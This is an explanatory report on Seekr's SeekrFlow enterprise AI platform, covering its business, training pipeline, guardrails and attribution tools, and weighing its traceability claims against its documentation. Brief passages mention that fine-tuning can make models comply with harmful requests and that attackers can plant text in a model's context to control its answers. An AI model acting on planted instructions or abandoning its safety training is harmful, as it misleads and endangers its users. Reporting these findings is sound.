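# SeekrFlow: how Seekr's enterprise AI platform works and how far its claims of explainable, trustworthy AI are supported

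## What SeekrFlow is, who sells it and where it runs

SeekrFlow is a software platform for building applications on large language models, AI systems that write text by predicting what comes next. Companies and US government agencies use it to adapt these models to their own documents and rules, run them, and investigate where an answer came from. Seekr Technologies of Reston, Virginia, sells it mainly to buyers who may have to justify an AI's output to others, such as banks, telecom operators and defense agencies. Seekr promises on its website that "every output is traceable to the data that produced it."

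Nearly all the public detail about the platform comes from Seekr itself, so it is good evidence of what the company claims and how it designed the product, but weak evidence that the product works. The developer documentation is still useful because it sometimes specifies narrower features than the sales pages describe.

### The company

Pat Condo, the chief executive, founded Seekr in 2021. Its early products scored web content and podcasts for quality and civility. Intel's customer profile *Seekr* describes the company building models on Intel's cloud to evaluate and generate content. SeekrFlow still includes some of that work. Its ContentGuard model rates podcast transcripts for hostility and risk to advertisers, using the same scoring system that Seekr used in its podcast product SeekrAlign.

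SeekrFlow's launch is best dated to June 4, 2024, when Seekr announced its "public release" (Seekr, 2024). On September 4, Seekr released a self-service version that businesses could sign up for online, and the trade press treated that as the debut, as in SiliconANGLE's *Seekr debuts SeekrFlow platform for training and deploying trustworthy enterprise-ready AI* (2024).

Seekr states on its fact page that it raised $100 million in June 2025 at a $1.2 billion valuation. But in that month's press release, Seekr (2025) announced only that it had "commenced" a round led by Danu Venture Group and AMD Ventures, the investment arm of the chipmaker AMD, and that on June 17 it had completed the first closing of a planned $100 million. A first closing is the point at which the earliest investors commit their money. The release doesn't give the amount committed, so it does not establish that Seekr had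 the full $100 million that month. In the same release, Seekr reported 2024 revenue of over $18 million from more than 30 customers, which makes the valuation more than sixty times that year's sales.

### Base models, fine-tuning, retrieval and agents

A base model, such as Meta's Llama or Alibaba's Qwen, is one that another developer has already trained on a very large body of text. It can write fluently about most subjects, but it has not been trained on a particular company's internal manual.

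Fine-tuning is one way to give the model the information in the manual. It continues the model's training on a smaller set of specialized examples, which changes its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Another way is retrieval, which doesn't change the parameters. Software searches the company's documents for relevant passages and gives them to the model along with the question.

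When a rule changes, a company that relies on retrieval replaces a file, while one that relies on fine-tuning has to train the model again. Retrieval also makes answers easier to explain, because someone can point to the retrieved passage. Fine-tuning spreads the effect of each example across the model's parameters, so nobody can simply look it up.

An agent is a model that plans steps and calls tools, such as file search or web search, to finish a task. It may run several searches or pass part of the task to another agent before it answers.

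### One document's way through the platform

Suppose an insurer wants an AI assistant for its claims staff and has a 200-page PDF manual for them. An employee uploads the file through a web browser. The browser interface accepts 20 files at a time, each up to 150 MB, while programmers can submit 5,000 or more files in a single call.

SeekrFlow then converts the PDF to Markdown, a plain-text format that marks headings and tables with simple symbols. Conversion has a fast mode and an accurate mode. In its release notes, Seekr recommends the accurate mode for contracts, compliance records and other material where precision is critical, because it preserves tables and the order of headings exactly. The browser interface always uses the fast mode for these jobs, so customers who want the accurate mode have to write code using the software development kit (SDK). If conversion garbles a table of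 claim limits, the error passes into everything later built on the text, and a trace could lead a reader to the right page of the manual even though the model was given different text.

From the converted text the insurer can make a searchable index, a set of training data, or both.

SeekrFlow splits the manual into chunks to build the index, which Seekr calls a vector store. The default chunk size in the browser is 800 tokens (words or parts of words), of which 400 overlap with the neighboring chunk, so a rule that crosses a boundary has a good chance of appearing whole in one of them. An embedding model converts each chunk into a long list of numbers, with similar lists for passages with similar meanings. The search converts a question in the same way and returns the chunks whose numbers are closest, so a query about burst pipes can find a section headed "escape of water". At this stage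 the platform also records each chunk's page, lines and headings, which it needs later to trace sources.

To create training data, the employee writes a goal, such as "an assistant that answers adjusters' questions in line with our manual", and the platform generates question-and-answer pairs from the documents. Seekr calls this method of training a model from rules "principle alignment". Since a 2026 update, the platform stops the job early if the instructions are empty or unrelated to the documents.

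Fine-tuning on those pairs is optional, and many customers may never do it. According to Seekr's documentation, simple applications might use only an agent with a base model. To fine-tune, the employee chooses a base model, the amount of hardware and the number of training passes over the data, then watches a chart of the model's error as the job runs.

Deployment then loads the chosen model onto dedicated chips and gives it an address where other software can send questions. Last, the employee sets up the agent by giving it a name, written instructions, a model and a list of tools. Two file search settings considerably affect the answers. The first is the number of passages to fetch, and Seekr suggests 5 to 10 for precision and 20 to 50 for breadth. The second is a minimum similarity score, and the search discards any passage that scores below it.

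An adjuster can now ask whether a policy covers a flooded basement. The agent searches the manual and writes a reply, and the adjuster can press a button to see which passages influenced which sentences.

### The models underneath

Most of the models in SeekrFlow's library are open-weight, meaning their developers have published the parameters for anyone to download, so customers can fine-tune them and run them on their own machines. The documentation lists several generations of Llama and Qwen, models from Mistral, Google's Gemma family, smaller DeepSeek models, Microsoft's Phi-3 and two sizes of OpenAI's GPT-OSS. These range from about 1 billion to 120 billion parameters, and a 2025 release added a Qwen model with 235 billion. None of the listed models came out after August 2025, though Seekr refers customers to its API for the complete catalog.

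At the September 2024 launch, SiliconANGLE reported that SeekrFlow would work with virtually any model a customer wanted to bring, including closed ones such as GPT-4. The documented support for closed models is narrower and came later. In 2026 Seekr let some self-hosted customers run agents on Anthropic's Claude 4.5 through Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting access to other developers' models. At first those agents could not use file search, so they could not consult the customer's indexed documents, which is the main thing a business like the insurer's needs them to do. Later releases extended Bedrock support to document conversion and index building, and added Azure AI Foundry, Microsoft's equivalent service.

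Seekr describes itself as "not a foundation model lab", though it has some models of its own, including ContentGuard, and the 2025 funding release mentions others for satellite imagery. Meta, Alibaba, Mistral and other companies trained the base models in the library, mostly on unpublished data. When Llama answers from that original training, Seekr cannot identify the documents behind the answer. For Claude, Seekr also lacks the model's parameters.

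Seekr tells users in its documentation that if a trace returns no sources, the response did not rest on documents or tools, and that this is "expected for responses based on general knowledge". So the promise that every output is traceable can hold, at best, for the part of an answer that comes from the customer's fine-tuning examples or from material in the agent's context. The size of that part will vary with the task. An answer about a claims limit should come almost wholly from the manual, while judging whether a claimant's story is plausible relies much more on the base model.

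### Where it runs

In the simplest arrangement, Seekr runs the service itself and customers reach it through a browser. Its hardware has changed since the launch. In 2024 Seekr promoted Intel's Gaudi chips and Intel's cloud, while the current interface offers AMD's MI300X. In 2025 Seekr signed a multi-year agreement to use Oracle's cloud with those AMD chips, and Oracle describes a joint sales effort that extends to the federal government.

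Other customers host SeekrFlow themselves. The release notes cover installations on Amazon's cloud, on AWS GovCloud (Amazon's separate regions for sensitive US government work), on Oracle's cloud with NVIDIA chips, and on an appliance, a machine the customer keeps on its premises. Seekr also offers the platform for edge sites, where computers run close to the source of the data, such as in a vehicle or a shop, and for air-gapped sites, which have no connection to outside networks.

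On the managed service, customers rely on Seekr's promise never to use one customer's data to train another customer's models. A customer that hosts the platform itself can instead keep the manual, the index and the fine-tuned model inside an account or building it controls, and can block outgoing traffic. It must also supply the chips and install the updates. An air-gapped site loses any feature that needs a connection, including web search and Claude through Bedrock, so it can only use open-weight models on local hardware.

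Self-hosted customers have also had to wait for some features. The first self-hosted release included fine-tuning, agents and document processing, but Seekr listed no explainability tools in it. Attribution, which traces an answer to training examples or retrieved passages, came later, as did fine-tuning on images and the scoring functions for reinforcement tuning. By contrast, Seekr announced the outside models from Bedrock and Azure for self-hosted installations.

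The release notes don't make clear exactly when the self-hosted version caught up with the managed one. According to one 2025 entry, the self-hosted interface matches the managed one for everything released through September 2025, including explainability and agent logs. A separate entry on "feature parity" lists explainability as newly added and tracing based on Logfire, a monitoring tool, as still unavailable in self-hosted deployments. A defense agency or bank that hosts SeekrFlow itself for security reasons is also the sort of customer most likely to need a full record of an agent's steps, so it has good reason to ask Seekr which agent logs its installation will produce.

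### Government customers and partners

Much of Seekr's publicity is about defense work, and the announcements mix agency contracts with partnerships between companies that hope to win contracts together.

The clearest contract dates from January 28, 2026, when Seekr (2026) announced an award from the US Army's Aviation and Missile Center, part of the Army's research and development command. Seekr is to deploy agents that look for weaknesses in the center's weapon systems and generate new attacks against them, so that Army teams can rehearse what an adversary might try. Seekr names the Patriot and THAAD missile-defense batteries as examples of systems under threat but gives no contract value. In May 2025 it had announced smaller Army research awards, including a Phase I award to develop AI for edge and "austere" environments, where computing power and connections are scarce.

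The two best-known deals of 2026 are partnerships. In March, Seekr (2026) announced a collaboration with GDIT, the information-technology arm of the defense contractor General Dynamics, to develop agents for government. In June, SNC (2026), an aerospace and defense company also known as Sierra Nevada Corporation, announced that SeekrFlow would become the AI platform for a joint effort across its military systems. The first product is meant to help aircrews rank threats and choose a course of action, and SNC expected initial capabilities to be in operational use in as little as a few months. SNC mentioned no government order or sum of money, and one task of the joint steering committee, which includes both chief executives, is to coordinate the "pursuit of joint opportunities".

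In an August 2026 item on its fact page, Seekr says it was selected "for NGA", the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. This is also easy to misread, because Enabled Intelligence, a private firm, made the selection.

Sweetspot's *SEEKR TECHNOLOGIES INC*, an undated entry in a directory of federal contractors, lists five awards to Seekr with a total of $2,636,868 in obligations, the amounts the government has formally committed to pay. The Army accounts for $2,496,719 of this, in three awards, and the Navy for most of the rest. The entry gives totals by agency without contract names, so it does not show what the January 2026 award is worth or whether the total includes it. Classified work and sales through resellers could also be missing. The five awards together equal about a seventh of the revenue Seekr reported for 2024 alone. Unless the missing sales are large, most of the company's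 income has come from sources other than direct federal contracts.

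## How SeekrFlow turns an organization's rules into model training

If the insurer fine-tunes a model on its claims manual, principle alignment supplies the training examples. Nick Sabharwal, Seekr's vice president of product, announced the method in *Principle Alignment* (2024). He described it as a combination of data generation, fine-tuning and guardrails that keep the finished model's answers within the customer's rules.

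Seekr promotes the method mainly as a way to save labor. Sabharwal says that annotators can take months to write and label examples by hand, and that automatic generation gives more consistent data. Writing examples by hand is a real bottleneck. *Synthesizing question answering data from financial documents* describes a similar pipeline for the same reason, since small models need question-and-answer pairs that experts would otherwise have to write. Seekr also argues that fine-tuning saves money later, because a model trained on the rules doesn't need a long prompt explaining them with every question.

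### From a regulation to a set of questions

Seekr holds two patents with the same title, on aligning language models and multimodal models (which also handle images or sound) with "domain-specific principles". The US patent office issued the first, US 12,124,932, in October 2024 and the second, US 12,182,678, that December. A third patent, *Agentic workflow system and method for generating synthetic data* (Poulis, Bauer, Mesa and colleagues, 2025), incorporates the full text of both and adds the wording of the prompts that produce the training data. Seekr's *Virtual Patent Marking* lists all three under SeekrFlow and the company's podcast product, so the platform probably works roughly as they describe, though patents often cover variants that a company never ships.

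The third patent uses the US Food and Drug Administration's rules on registering cosmetics factories as an example. The software first turns the document into a tree, in which each section has a heading, text and possibly subsections. In SeekrFlow's documentation, Seekr asks customers who upload JSON, a format for structured data, to use the same structure. It tells those who upload Markdown files to use the correct heading levels and not to skip any. If a heading is missing, an exemption could end up under the wrong rule.

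A language model called the teacher then summarizes the tree from the bottom up, starting with the smallest sections and combining the summaries at each level into a summary of the section above. The summary of a general rule on page 3 can therefore include exceptions from page 40, provided both are in the same branch of the tree. The model's prompt forbids adding information.

Next, the teacher decides whether each section is relevant to the customer's stated goal, and is prompted to answer yes when unsure. For every relevant section, it writes a set number of question-and-answer pairs. Broad sections should mostly produce "why" and "how" questions, and narrow ones "who", "what" and "when". Each question must make sense on its own, so it cannot refer to "this section". The teacher then looks for subsections that could improve an answer, reads them and revises the answer without making it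 much longer. Finally, the software adds a pair on what the whole section is about.

This process turns the cosmetics rules into questions about who registers, by when, where to get the form and whether there is a fee.

Poulis and colleagues also describe other ways of making training examples, such as searching the web or turning each rule into a small program that labels text. Their sample program for illegal drugs looks for words such as "cocaine" and "marijuana". It applies the label "Illegal Drugs" to a passage about the risks and benefits of medical marijuana. The program detects the topic but can't determine whether anyone has broken a rule.

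### Checking the pairs

In the patent, a critic step grades the generated examples for accuracy, quality and fit with the rules, and sends the failures back for rewriting. The critic may not check every example. In one passage it receives "a sample" of them, and the legal claims, which define what the patent protects, don't include the critic.

The system can also pause for human input. For example, the FDA text says that a factory owner "is requested to register", but the teacher drafts a question about whether all such factories are "required" to register. The system then prompts a person to say whether registration is mandatory or voluntary. The question is sensible, since a careless reader could easily miss the distinction.

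But the patent's own sample output confuses requests with requirements. In one finished question-and-answer pair, the question is who "is required to register", and the answer is that owners "are requested to". The regulation says that an owner "should" register within 30 days, but after two rounds of refinement the summary says that registration "must occur" within 30 days, even though it still calls the scheme voluntary. A compliance assistant trained on that text could wrongly tell a cosmetics maker that it had broken a rule by ignoring a request.

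Errors like this are a known weakness of machine-written pairs. Saadaoui and Alonso, who study how to generate questions from specialist documents, warn that language models can produce factually inconsistent pairs in technical fields. They propose having several agents criticize and refine each other's work.

Human review is the other safeguard. Seekr's *Using Principle Alignment* advises customers to have people review and refine the generated data before fine-tuning. The current step-by-step guide, which Seekr last modified in July 2026, puts the review earlier. Customers check the converted Markdown, set a system prompt (standing instructions for the model) and start the job. When it finishes, they use the output file's ID to create a fine-tuning job. The guide has no step for grading or approving individual pairs in the generated data.

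A customer can still review the pairs, but this reduces the labor the method saves. If the insurer's manual yielded 2,000 pairs and a claims expert spent one minute on each, the review would take about 33 hours. That is much less time than writing the pairs by hand, and the review is probably worthwhile because SeekrFlow could later trace an answer back to a pair whose error no one corrected.

### Knowing a rule and obeying it

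In a sample question-and-answer pair from Seekr's documentation, the question is whom to contact in the Department of Defense for clarification of the federal financial accounting standards. The answer is the Office of the Under Secretary of Defense (Comptroller), along with the names of the two units responsible. Training on this pair makes the model more likely to give the right office when asked.

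Suppose a budget officer with a report due in an hour asks the assistant to decide whether an unclear expense belongs in last year's accounts, saying that the Comptroller's office takes a week to reply. A model that has learned the first pair could name the correct office and then make the decision anyway. To train it to obey the rule, the customer would need examples of such requests, with answers in which the assistant declines to decide and offers to draft a question to the right office.

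SeekrFlow's pipeline is unlikely to produce many examples like that. The patent's prompt is for generating questions that can be answered at least partly from the text, and few manuals describe an employee pleading for an exception. Customers can write such examples themselves, but according to the documentation, they have to combine their own data with the generated pairs before training.

Seekr's *Custom AI built for your domain* says that fine-tuning on pairs aligns outputs with standards such as HIPAA, the US health privacy law, or GDPR, the European data protection law. But a model can describe either law accurately and still reveal a patient's diagnosis to someone who asks persuasively.

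AI labs that train on written principles usually have the model practice following them. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022 and Seekr's patent cites, the model answers requests designed to provoke harmful replies, criticizes its answers against a written principle and revises them. Training first uses these revisions, then the model's own judgments of which of two answers better fits the principles. A model trained this way still needs testing. *SpecEval* (2025) tests how well models adhere to their developers' published specifications, and in some comparisons uses judge models from other organizations. A Seekr customer could similarly test how well a fine-tuned model follows the customer's rules.

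### Reinforcement and preference tuning

SeekrFlow now offers other training methods better suited to shaping a model's behavior. In reinforcement tuning, the model writes several answers to a question, one or more graders score them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely.

Seekr's *Reinforcement tuning* lists four types of grader. One checks whether a number is correct, another looks for matching text, and a third measures how much the wording overlaps with a reference answer. The fourth uses a language model to rate how closely an answer matches the reference in meaning and quality. Customers give each grader a weight, and the weights must add up to 1. By default, 10% of the score depends on whether the model separates its reasoning from its final answer in the required format.

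All four compare the output with a reference answer, not directly with a rule. Suppose the insurer forbids staff to promise payment before an inspection, and the reference answer is "an adjuster must inspect the damage". The model writes, "Don't worry, we'll pay, but an adjuster must inspect the damage first." The weights are 0.1 for format, 0.4 for containing the reference text and 0.5 for the judge. If the answer gets full marks on the first two and 0.3 from the judge, its total is 0.1 + 0.4 + 0.15 = 0.65, a fairly good score for an answer that breaks the rule. Better weights and a fuller reference answer would help, but the customer has to come up with them.

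The customer also has to supply the situations for training. Seekr's *Reinforcement tuning (GRPO)* lists among the requirements prompts that cover the range of cases where quality matters, reference answers, and a base model that can already produce reasonable candidate answers. With good examples of people pressing for exceptions, this method could teach a rule better than pairs drawn from the manual.

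Seekr also mentions preference tuning in its documentation. In general, this method trains a model on comparisons between a better and a worse answer to the same question. Principle alignment produces only one answer per question, so customers would have to get the comparisons elsewhere.

Seekr has deprecated a third method, context-grounded fine-tuning, and set November 9, 2026 as its end date, although the company's marketing page presents it as one of three main options. The method taught a model to use material fetched from outside sources, which suited information that changes often. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes a similar service built on graders, but OpenAI is winding down its whole fine-tuning platform and has closed it to new users.

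### Does training on generated pairs work?

Seekr recommends fine-tuning partly as a way to put knowledge into a model. Its *Standard Fine-Tuning Data* gives the example of a training resource for US customs officers that has "deep knowledge" of how international drug cartels operate and are organized. In the 2024 announcement, Sabharwal wrote that principle alignment could reduce reliance on retrieval in some cases.

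Some of the research that Seekr's own patent cites is evidence against using further training to teach a model new facts. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman et al., 2024) found that models learned unfamiliar facts slowly and became more prone to invent answers as they learned them. *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (Ovadia et al., 2024) found that retrieval did better than continued training on plain text for both familiar and new facts, and that models learned a new fact more easily from many different wordings of it. That last finding gives some support to generating training data in bulk, though the patent's prompt asks for unique questions rather than many versions of the same one.

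More recent evidence on generated pairs is more favorable. *Automatic Dataset Generation for Knowledge Intensive Question Answering Tasks* (2025) describes a system much like Seekr's, which writes pairs automatically and fine-tunes a model on them, and reports gains in coherence and factual accuracy. The study relied on automatic measures, several of which score how closely an answer resembles a reference text. Such measures can miss errors that matter in a rulebook. For example, "Owners are requested to register within 30 days" shares seven of its eight words with "Owners are required to register within 30 days" but turns an obligation into a request.

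Seekr's documentation is also more cautious than its marketing. It warns that larger sets of principles may need additional pre-training, a heavier form of training on large amounts of text, before the results are satisfactory. The insurer would do better to rely on retrieval for facts that must be exact, such as claim limits, and to use fine-tuning for tone, format and habits of response.

There is much less evidence that generated pairs make a model follow rules. The 2025 patent compares aligned models with Llama 2 and GPT-4 in six domains, but it shows only one prompt for each. In the civility example, the aligned model classifies a podcast rant as a general attack, Llama 2 calls it severe, and GPT-4 finds no attack. According to the patent, the aligned model's answer is correct under Seekr's own civility standard. The example illustrates what the method is meant to do, but it doesn't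 show how often the method works.

Fine-tuning can also weaken a base model's safety training. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi et al., 2023) found that even ordinary, harmless training data could make models more willing to comply with harmful requests. A customer that fine-tunes a model should therefore repeat its safety tests afterward.

### The promised guardrails

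The 2024 announcement addressed some of these problems. Sabharwal wrote that SeekrFlow could generate guardrails to keep a model's outputs "within the boundaries of the defined principles" during use. The patent describes how this might work. The model could check its own draft against the rules before replying, or separate software could rank several candidate answers by comparing them with a database of facts drawn from the customer's documents.

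Seekr's current documentation, *Content moderation*, describes two models. ContentGuard is the podcast model, and Seekr recommends Llama Guard 3 for filtering the output of language models. Meta's *Llama-Guard-3-8B* describes Llama Guard 3 as a classifier for prompts and responses, trained on a standard list of hazards. The categories Seekr lists for it include hate, violence, self-harm, weapons and privacy violations.

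If the insurer's assistant promised a payment before the inspection, Llama Guard would have no basis for flagging it, because the sentence is polite and contains nothing hazardous. Seekr's *Meta Llama-Guard model* says that customers cannot currently fine-tune the classifier or add their own categories through SeekrFlow, so the insurer can't add a rule against such promises there. It suggests hosting a modified version elsewhere. Customers also have to build the response to a warning, such as blocking the answer or sending it to a person.

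Seekr's documentation is inconsistent about what the classifier returns. According to the general moderation page, it returns confidence scores, but according to the Llama Guard page, it returns no scores, only a safe or unsafe label for each category. A team would need those scores to block clear violations automatically and send borderline cases to staff.

Seekr's marketing page *Content Moderation* describes an application that customers can retrain on moderation examples as their policies change. This is the nearest thing to moderation built around a customer's policy, and it could work well for a company with a good collection of labeled cases. But the 2024 announcement promised a different product, guardrails that SeekrFlow generates from the rulebook.

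### Three times more accurate than what?

In 2024, Sabharwal wrote that principle alignment could make models up to 3 times more accurate and 6 times more relevant to a business's needs, while cutting the cost of data preparation by an average of 9 times and making it 2.5 times faster. Seekr's current marketing page drops the "up to" and gives the saving as 90%, close to the original ninefold reduction (about 89%), but describes it as "cheaper costs" without limiting it to data preparation. The page also says a customer can build a "production-grade" model in 30 minutes or less.

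Neither page gives the task, the model used for comparison, the number of questions or customers, or the scoring method. The speed figure also doesn't fit Sabharwal's statement in the same announcement that companies could have a customized model ready in hours instead of spending months preparing data. If manual preparation takes two months, doing it 2.5 times faster would still take more than three weeks.

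"Six times more relevant" is hard to interpret without knowing the scale. On a scale from 1 to 5, for example, no score could rise sixfold.

The significance of the accuracy claim depends on the starting point. Tripling a model's accuracy could mean going from 5 correct answers in 100 to 15, which still leaves 85 wrong, or from 30 to 90, which might make the model ready for careful use. A model that starts at 40 can't triple its score, because the maximum is 100.

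A base model without access to the insurer's manual will do badly on questions about it, so it is an easy baseline to beat. Suppose it gets 25 of 100 questions right, and fine-tuning raises that to 75. Seekr could truthfully advertise a threefold gain. But if the same base model scored 85 with retrieval and no fine-tuning, the insurer would have paid for training and ended up with a less accurate assistant.

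## How SeekrFlow traces an answer to its sources

Seekr claims that "every output is traceable to the data that produced it", which is a claim about causes. The company says that other vendors log what a model did, while SeekrFlow gives customers "receipts for why it did it". This is hard to deliver because a faithful explanation has to identify what produced the answer, and a passage can be relevant to an answer without having produced it. If the insurer's assistant answers that a policy excludes a flooded basement, a search of the manual will find a passage about flooding whether or not the model used it.

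Two of SeekrFlow's tools are meant to measure what influenced an answer. Training data attribution covers the question-and-answer pairs used in fine-tuning, and context attribution covers the material in the model's context when it answered. Source tracing, agent logs and confidence scores don't measure influence, although Seekr sometimes describes them as if they also explained the answer.

### Training data attribution

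The customer gives this tool a deployed fine-tuned model, a question and, optionally, the answer. In the browser, a user clicks "Influential Data" above a response, according to Seekr's *Test a model*. The tool returns a list of training pairs, each with an influence level.

Seekr says on its explainability page that an "internal evaluator LLM" assigns those levels. It rates each pair High, Medium, Low or Irrelevant, and the tool hides the irrelevant pairs. Seekr says in the developer guide that a high rating means the pair "strongly shaped the response".

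An evaluator model can assess how well a pair matches the answer, but the pair's text doesn't show how training on it changed the fine-tuned model's parameters. Seekr describes no step that measures that change, and its guide explains an empty list in terms of relevance, saying there may be no pairs "relevant to the prompt".

A pair's relevance to a question can overstate or understate its influence on the answer. Suppose one of the insurer's pairs defines "escape of water" to include burst pipes. The evaluator would probably rate it High for a question about burst pipes, but the base model may already have been able to give the same answer before fine-tuning. Suppose also that 300 pairs on theft, fire and windscreens all have answers beginning "Yes, the policy covers". Together they could make the model answer yes too readily, including to a question about floods. An evaluator looking for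 pairs about floods would rate them all Irrelevant.

The list is still useful for finding mistakes. If the assistant wrongly tells a cosmetics maker that registration is compulsory, a reviewer would first look for a pair with the same error, and the tool can find it without anyone reading thousands of others. Seekr says on its explainability page that users can click through to the passage used to generate a pair, but the result fields described in the developer guide include the source file's ID and no page or passage.

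If a customer leaves out the answer, the tool generates a new one, which may differ from the one that caused the complaint.

The tool has several documented limits:

- It works only for models trained after September 22, 2025.
- It doesn't work for models trained with preference or reinforcement tuning, even if an earlier round used ordinary pairs. A customer who uses these methods to improve behavior therefore loses the trace.
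- For a model fine-tuned in several rounds, it returns pairs only from the latest. If the insurer trains on the whole manual in January and adds 100 pairs in June, the June model's results will never include a January pair.
- It covers only the customer's fine-tuning examples, not the base model's original training data.

### Testing the ratings by retraining

A stricter definition of influence is the change in an answer if a pair had been left out of training:

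influence of a pair = P(answer | model trained on all pairs) − P(answer | model trained on all pairs except that one)

Here P is the probability that the model gives the answer in question. Measuring this for every pair would require training thousands of models, but checking Seekr's ratings would require far fewer.

The insurer could ask its fine-tuned model 20 questions and collect the pairs rated High for each. At 10 per question, that would be 200 of its 2,000 pairs. It would then train a second model without those 200, and a third without 200 others from the same chapters that the evaluator rated Low or Irrelevant. Suppose the first model assigns its original answers an average probability of 0.80. If that probability falls to 0.30 in the second model but only to 0.78 in the third, the ratings reflect influence. If it falls to about 0.78 in both, they don't. Training is partly random,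 so the insurer should repeat each run a few times.

Removing pairs in groups matters here because several may cover the same rule in different words, and dropping just one would then change little.

The insurer can first try an easier check by asking the base model the same question in Model Chat. If the base model already gives the answer, the pairs rated High were probably not necessary to produce it.

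Researchers also estimate influence without retraining the model. Influence functions, for example, estimate how the answer would change if a training example counted for slightly less. They use the model's gradients, which show how small changes to its parameters would affect its errors. These methods address the causal question more directly than an evaluator's opinion does, but they are sometimes wrong too. In *Concept Influence* (2026), Kowal and colleagues warn that attribution can favor training examples that superficially resemble an answer.

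Another approach is to add invented facts to the training data. A model is unlikely to have learned them anywhere else, so the tester knows the right source in advance. *DataDignity* (Li et al., 2026) tests provenance this way on 3,537 fabricated articles. The insurer could do the same on a small scale by adding a fictional policy clause to its training data and checking whether the tool finds it. But success would only show that the tool can find a matching pair, which a good search engine could also do. To test whether the clause influenced the answer, the insurer would still have to remove it and retrain the model.

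### Context attribution

Context attribution has a better basis, because removing a passage from a prompt is much easier than removing an example from a trained model. Seekr says it "removes a candidate source, regenerates, and measures how much the answer changes", and contrasts this with asking the model to cite its own sources. The contrast is fair, because a model asked for a citation can pick a plausible passage it never used, while a removal test at least checks whether the passage affected the answer.

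The tool divides the response into sentences and scores the sources for each one. According to Seekr's *Context attribution* guide for developers, scores run from −1 to 1. A positive score means removing the source would have changed the response, and a score near 0 means the source had little influence. Negative scores are uncommon and mean the source may have worked against the answer.

Seekr doesn't publish its formula. The general method is called leave-one-out, and in its simplest form it is:

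influence of a source = P(answer | question, all sources) − P(answer | question, all sources except that one)

Researchers usually use the logarithm of the probability, because the probability of any long text is tiny. In *AttriBoT*, Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024) call leave-one-out a principled method but note that it can require too much computation to be practical for large models, because the model must run again for each removal. They developed faster approximations.

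#### When two sources support the same fact

Leave-one-out has a well-known blind spot. Suppose, as an illustration, that the insurer's manual says "we do not pay for flood damage below ground level", and a staff bulletin says "basements are excluded from flood cover". The assistant answers that the policy excludes the flooded basement. Its probability of giving that answer depends on what it can see:

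| Sources available | Probability of the answer |
|---|---|
| Manual and bulletin | 0.90 |
| Manual only | 0.88 |
| Bulletin only | 0.87 |
| Neither | 0.05 |

With both the manual and the bulletin removed, the model would hardly ever give this answer. But removing only the manual lowers the answer's probability by 0.03, and removing only the bulletin lowers it by 0.02, so testing one removal at a time makes both sources look almost irrelevant.

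Seekr says it collapses duplicate sources so that copies don't split the credit. That should help with identical text, but Seekr doesn't say whether the tool detects when two passages make the same point in different words. SeekrFlow's index could cause a similar problem, because neighboring chunks overlap by half by default, so most sentences in the manual appear in two chunks that are not identical overall.

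A better solution is to remove sources in combination. *ContextCite* (2024), the main research precedent for this kind of tool, repeatedly removes random sets of sources and fits a simple statistical model to estimate how much each source contributes. In the illustration, the answer's average probability is 0.89 with the manual and 0.46 without it, giving equal weight to the cases with and without the bulletin. The manual's estimated effect is therefore 0.43 instead of 0.03, and the bulletin's is 0.42.

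SeekrFlow probably does something similar. According to Seekr's *Context attribution* reference, customers can set the number of "ablation experiments", or removals, from 32 to 256. Ten full chunks could easily contain 300 sentences, so at the default sentence-level setting, even 256 removals would be too few to take them out one at a time. But Seekr doesn't describe how it chooses the removals or combines the results, so the insurer would have to test the tool on cases like the basement to see how well it works.

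The research on *ContextCite* gives some reason to expect such a method to work. Keeping only the sources it scored as most relevant improved question answering on several benchmarks. It also consistently identified text that an attacker had planted in the context to control the response, which matters for an agent that reads web pages. But these results are for the published method, and Seekr's version could be better or worse.

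#### What a score can and can't establish

Seekr's *Context attribution* overview warns that the tool finds correlation and "does not guarantee causal relationships in all cases". It also says that low scores across all sources "may indicate" that the model relied on prior knowledge. Seekr's browser guide, *Understand a response*, is less cautious about traces that return no sources, and treats them as proof that the response didn't rest on documents or tools. But the basement answer could produce very low scores while resting entirely on two documents.

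Fine-tuning makes this harder to interpret. If the insurer builds both its index and its training pairs from the same manual, the model may have learned the flood exclusion in training as well as retrieved it, in which case removing the passage would change little. Seekr's *Explainability* page recommends context attribution for retrieval and training data attribution for fine-tuning when an agent uses both, but neither tool measures how much each contributed to the answer.

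Seekr's sample output shows the problem. It gives a retrieved sentence a score of 0.87 for the statement that Paris is the capital of France. Almost any language model would make that statement without the source, so a removal test should give a score much closer to 0. The numbers may be made up to show the format, but a customer who took them as typical would expect high scores whenever a source agrees with an answer.

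A source can also strongly influence a sentence that misreports it. If the manual lists basements as covered "only with the flood extension" and the assistant writes that basements are covered, the assistant might well not have written that sentence without the passage. The passage would then get a high score even though the answer is wrong, so someone still has to read the passage to check the answer.

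It is also unclear which model the test runs on. Customers can submit a context, a question and a response as plain text, including text from outside SeekrFlow, and the listed parameters for that method don't include a model name. If Seekr uses a different model from the one that wrote the response, the score describes how the sources affect that other model. A customer whose agent runs on Claude should ask whether Claude does the reruns.

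Seekr has quickly expanded the tool's coverage. In March 2026, according to Seekr's *Release Notes* (2026), it covered only indexed documents and web search, not custom tools or sub-agents. The company later added the agent's own instructions and the outputs of tools and sub-agents called through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to link models to other software. Its marketing understates this coverage, since the explainability page still mentions only the original two sources.

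The same page says that context attribution gives teams "a defensible record" of which evidence produced which claim. But the browser tool doesn't keep that record by default, and its guide says that "source trace results are not saved" when the user exits. A compliance officer who wants to keep the results has to request the attribution through the API or SDK and store the output, preferably when the answer is generated.

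### Source tracing

The browser's "Run Source Trace" button runs context attribution. Source tracing is a separate feature, available to developers, that works more like a library catalog.

SeekrFlow traces an answer using the location it stored for each chunk during indexing. When an agent retrieves a chunk, the result includes an ID that links to the stored location and, through it, to the uploaded file. The insurer could trace an answer about basements to page 112 of its manual and download the manual to check the answer.

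This is probably the most dependable of SeekrFlow's tracing tools, because it doesn't rely on a model's estimates. The line numbers refer to the converted text, so a reviewer can also find conversion errors, such as a missing table column, by comparing that text with the original page. Files uploaded as Markdown or JSON have no page numbers. The customer also needs to keep old versions of its manual, since a trace is much less useful if the version it points to is gone.

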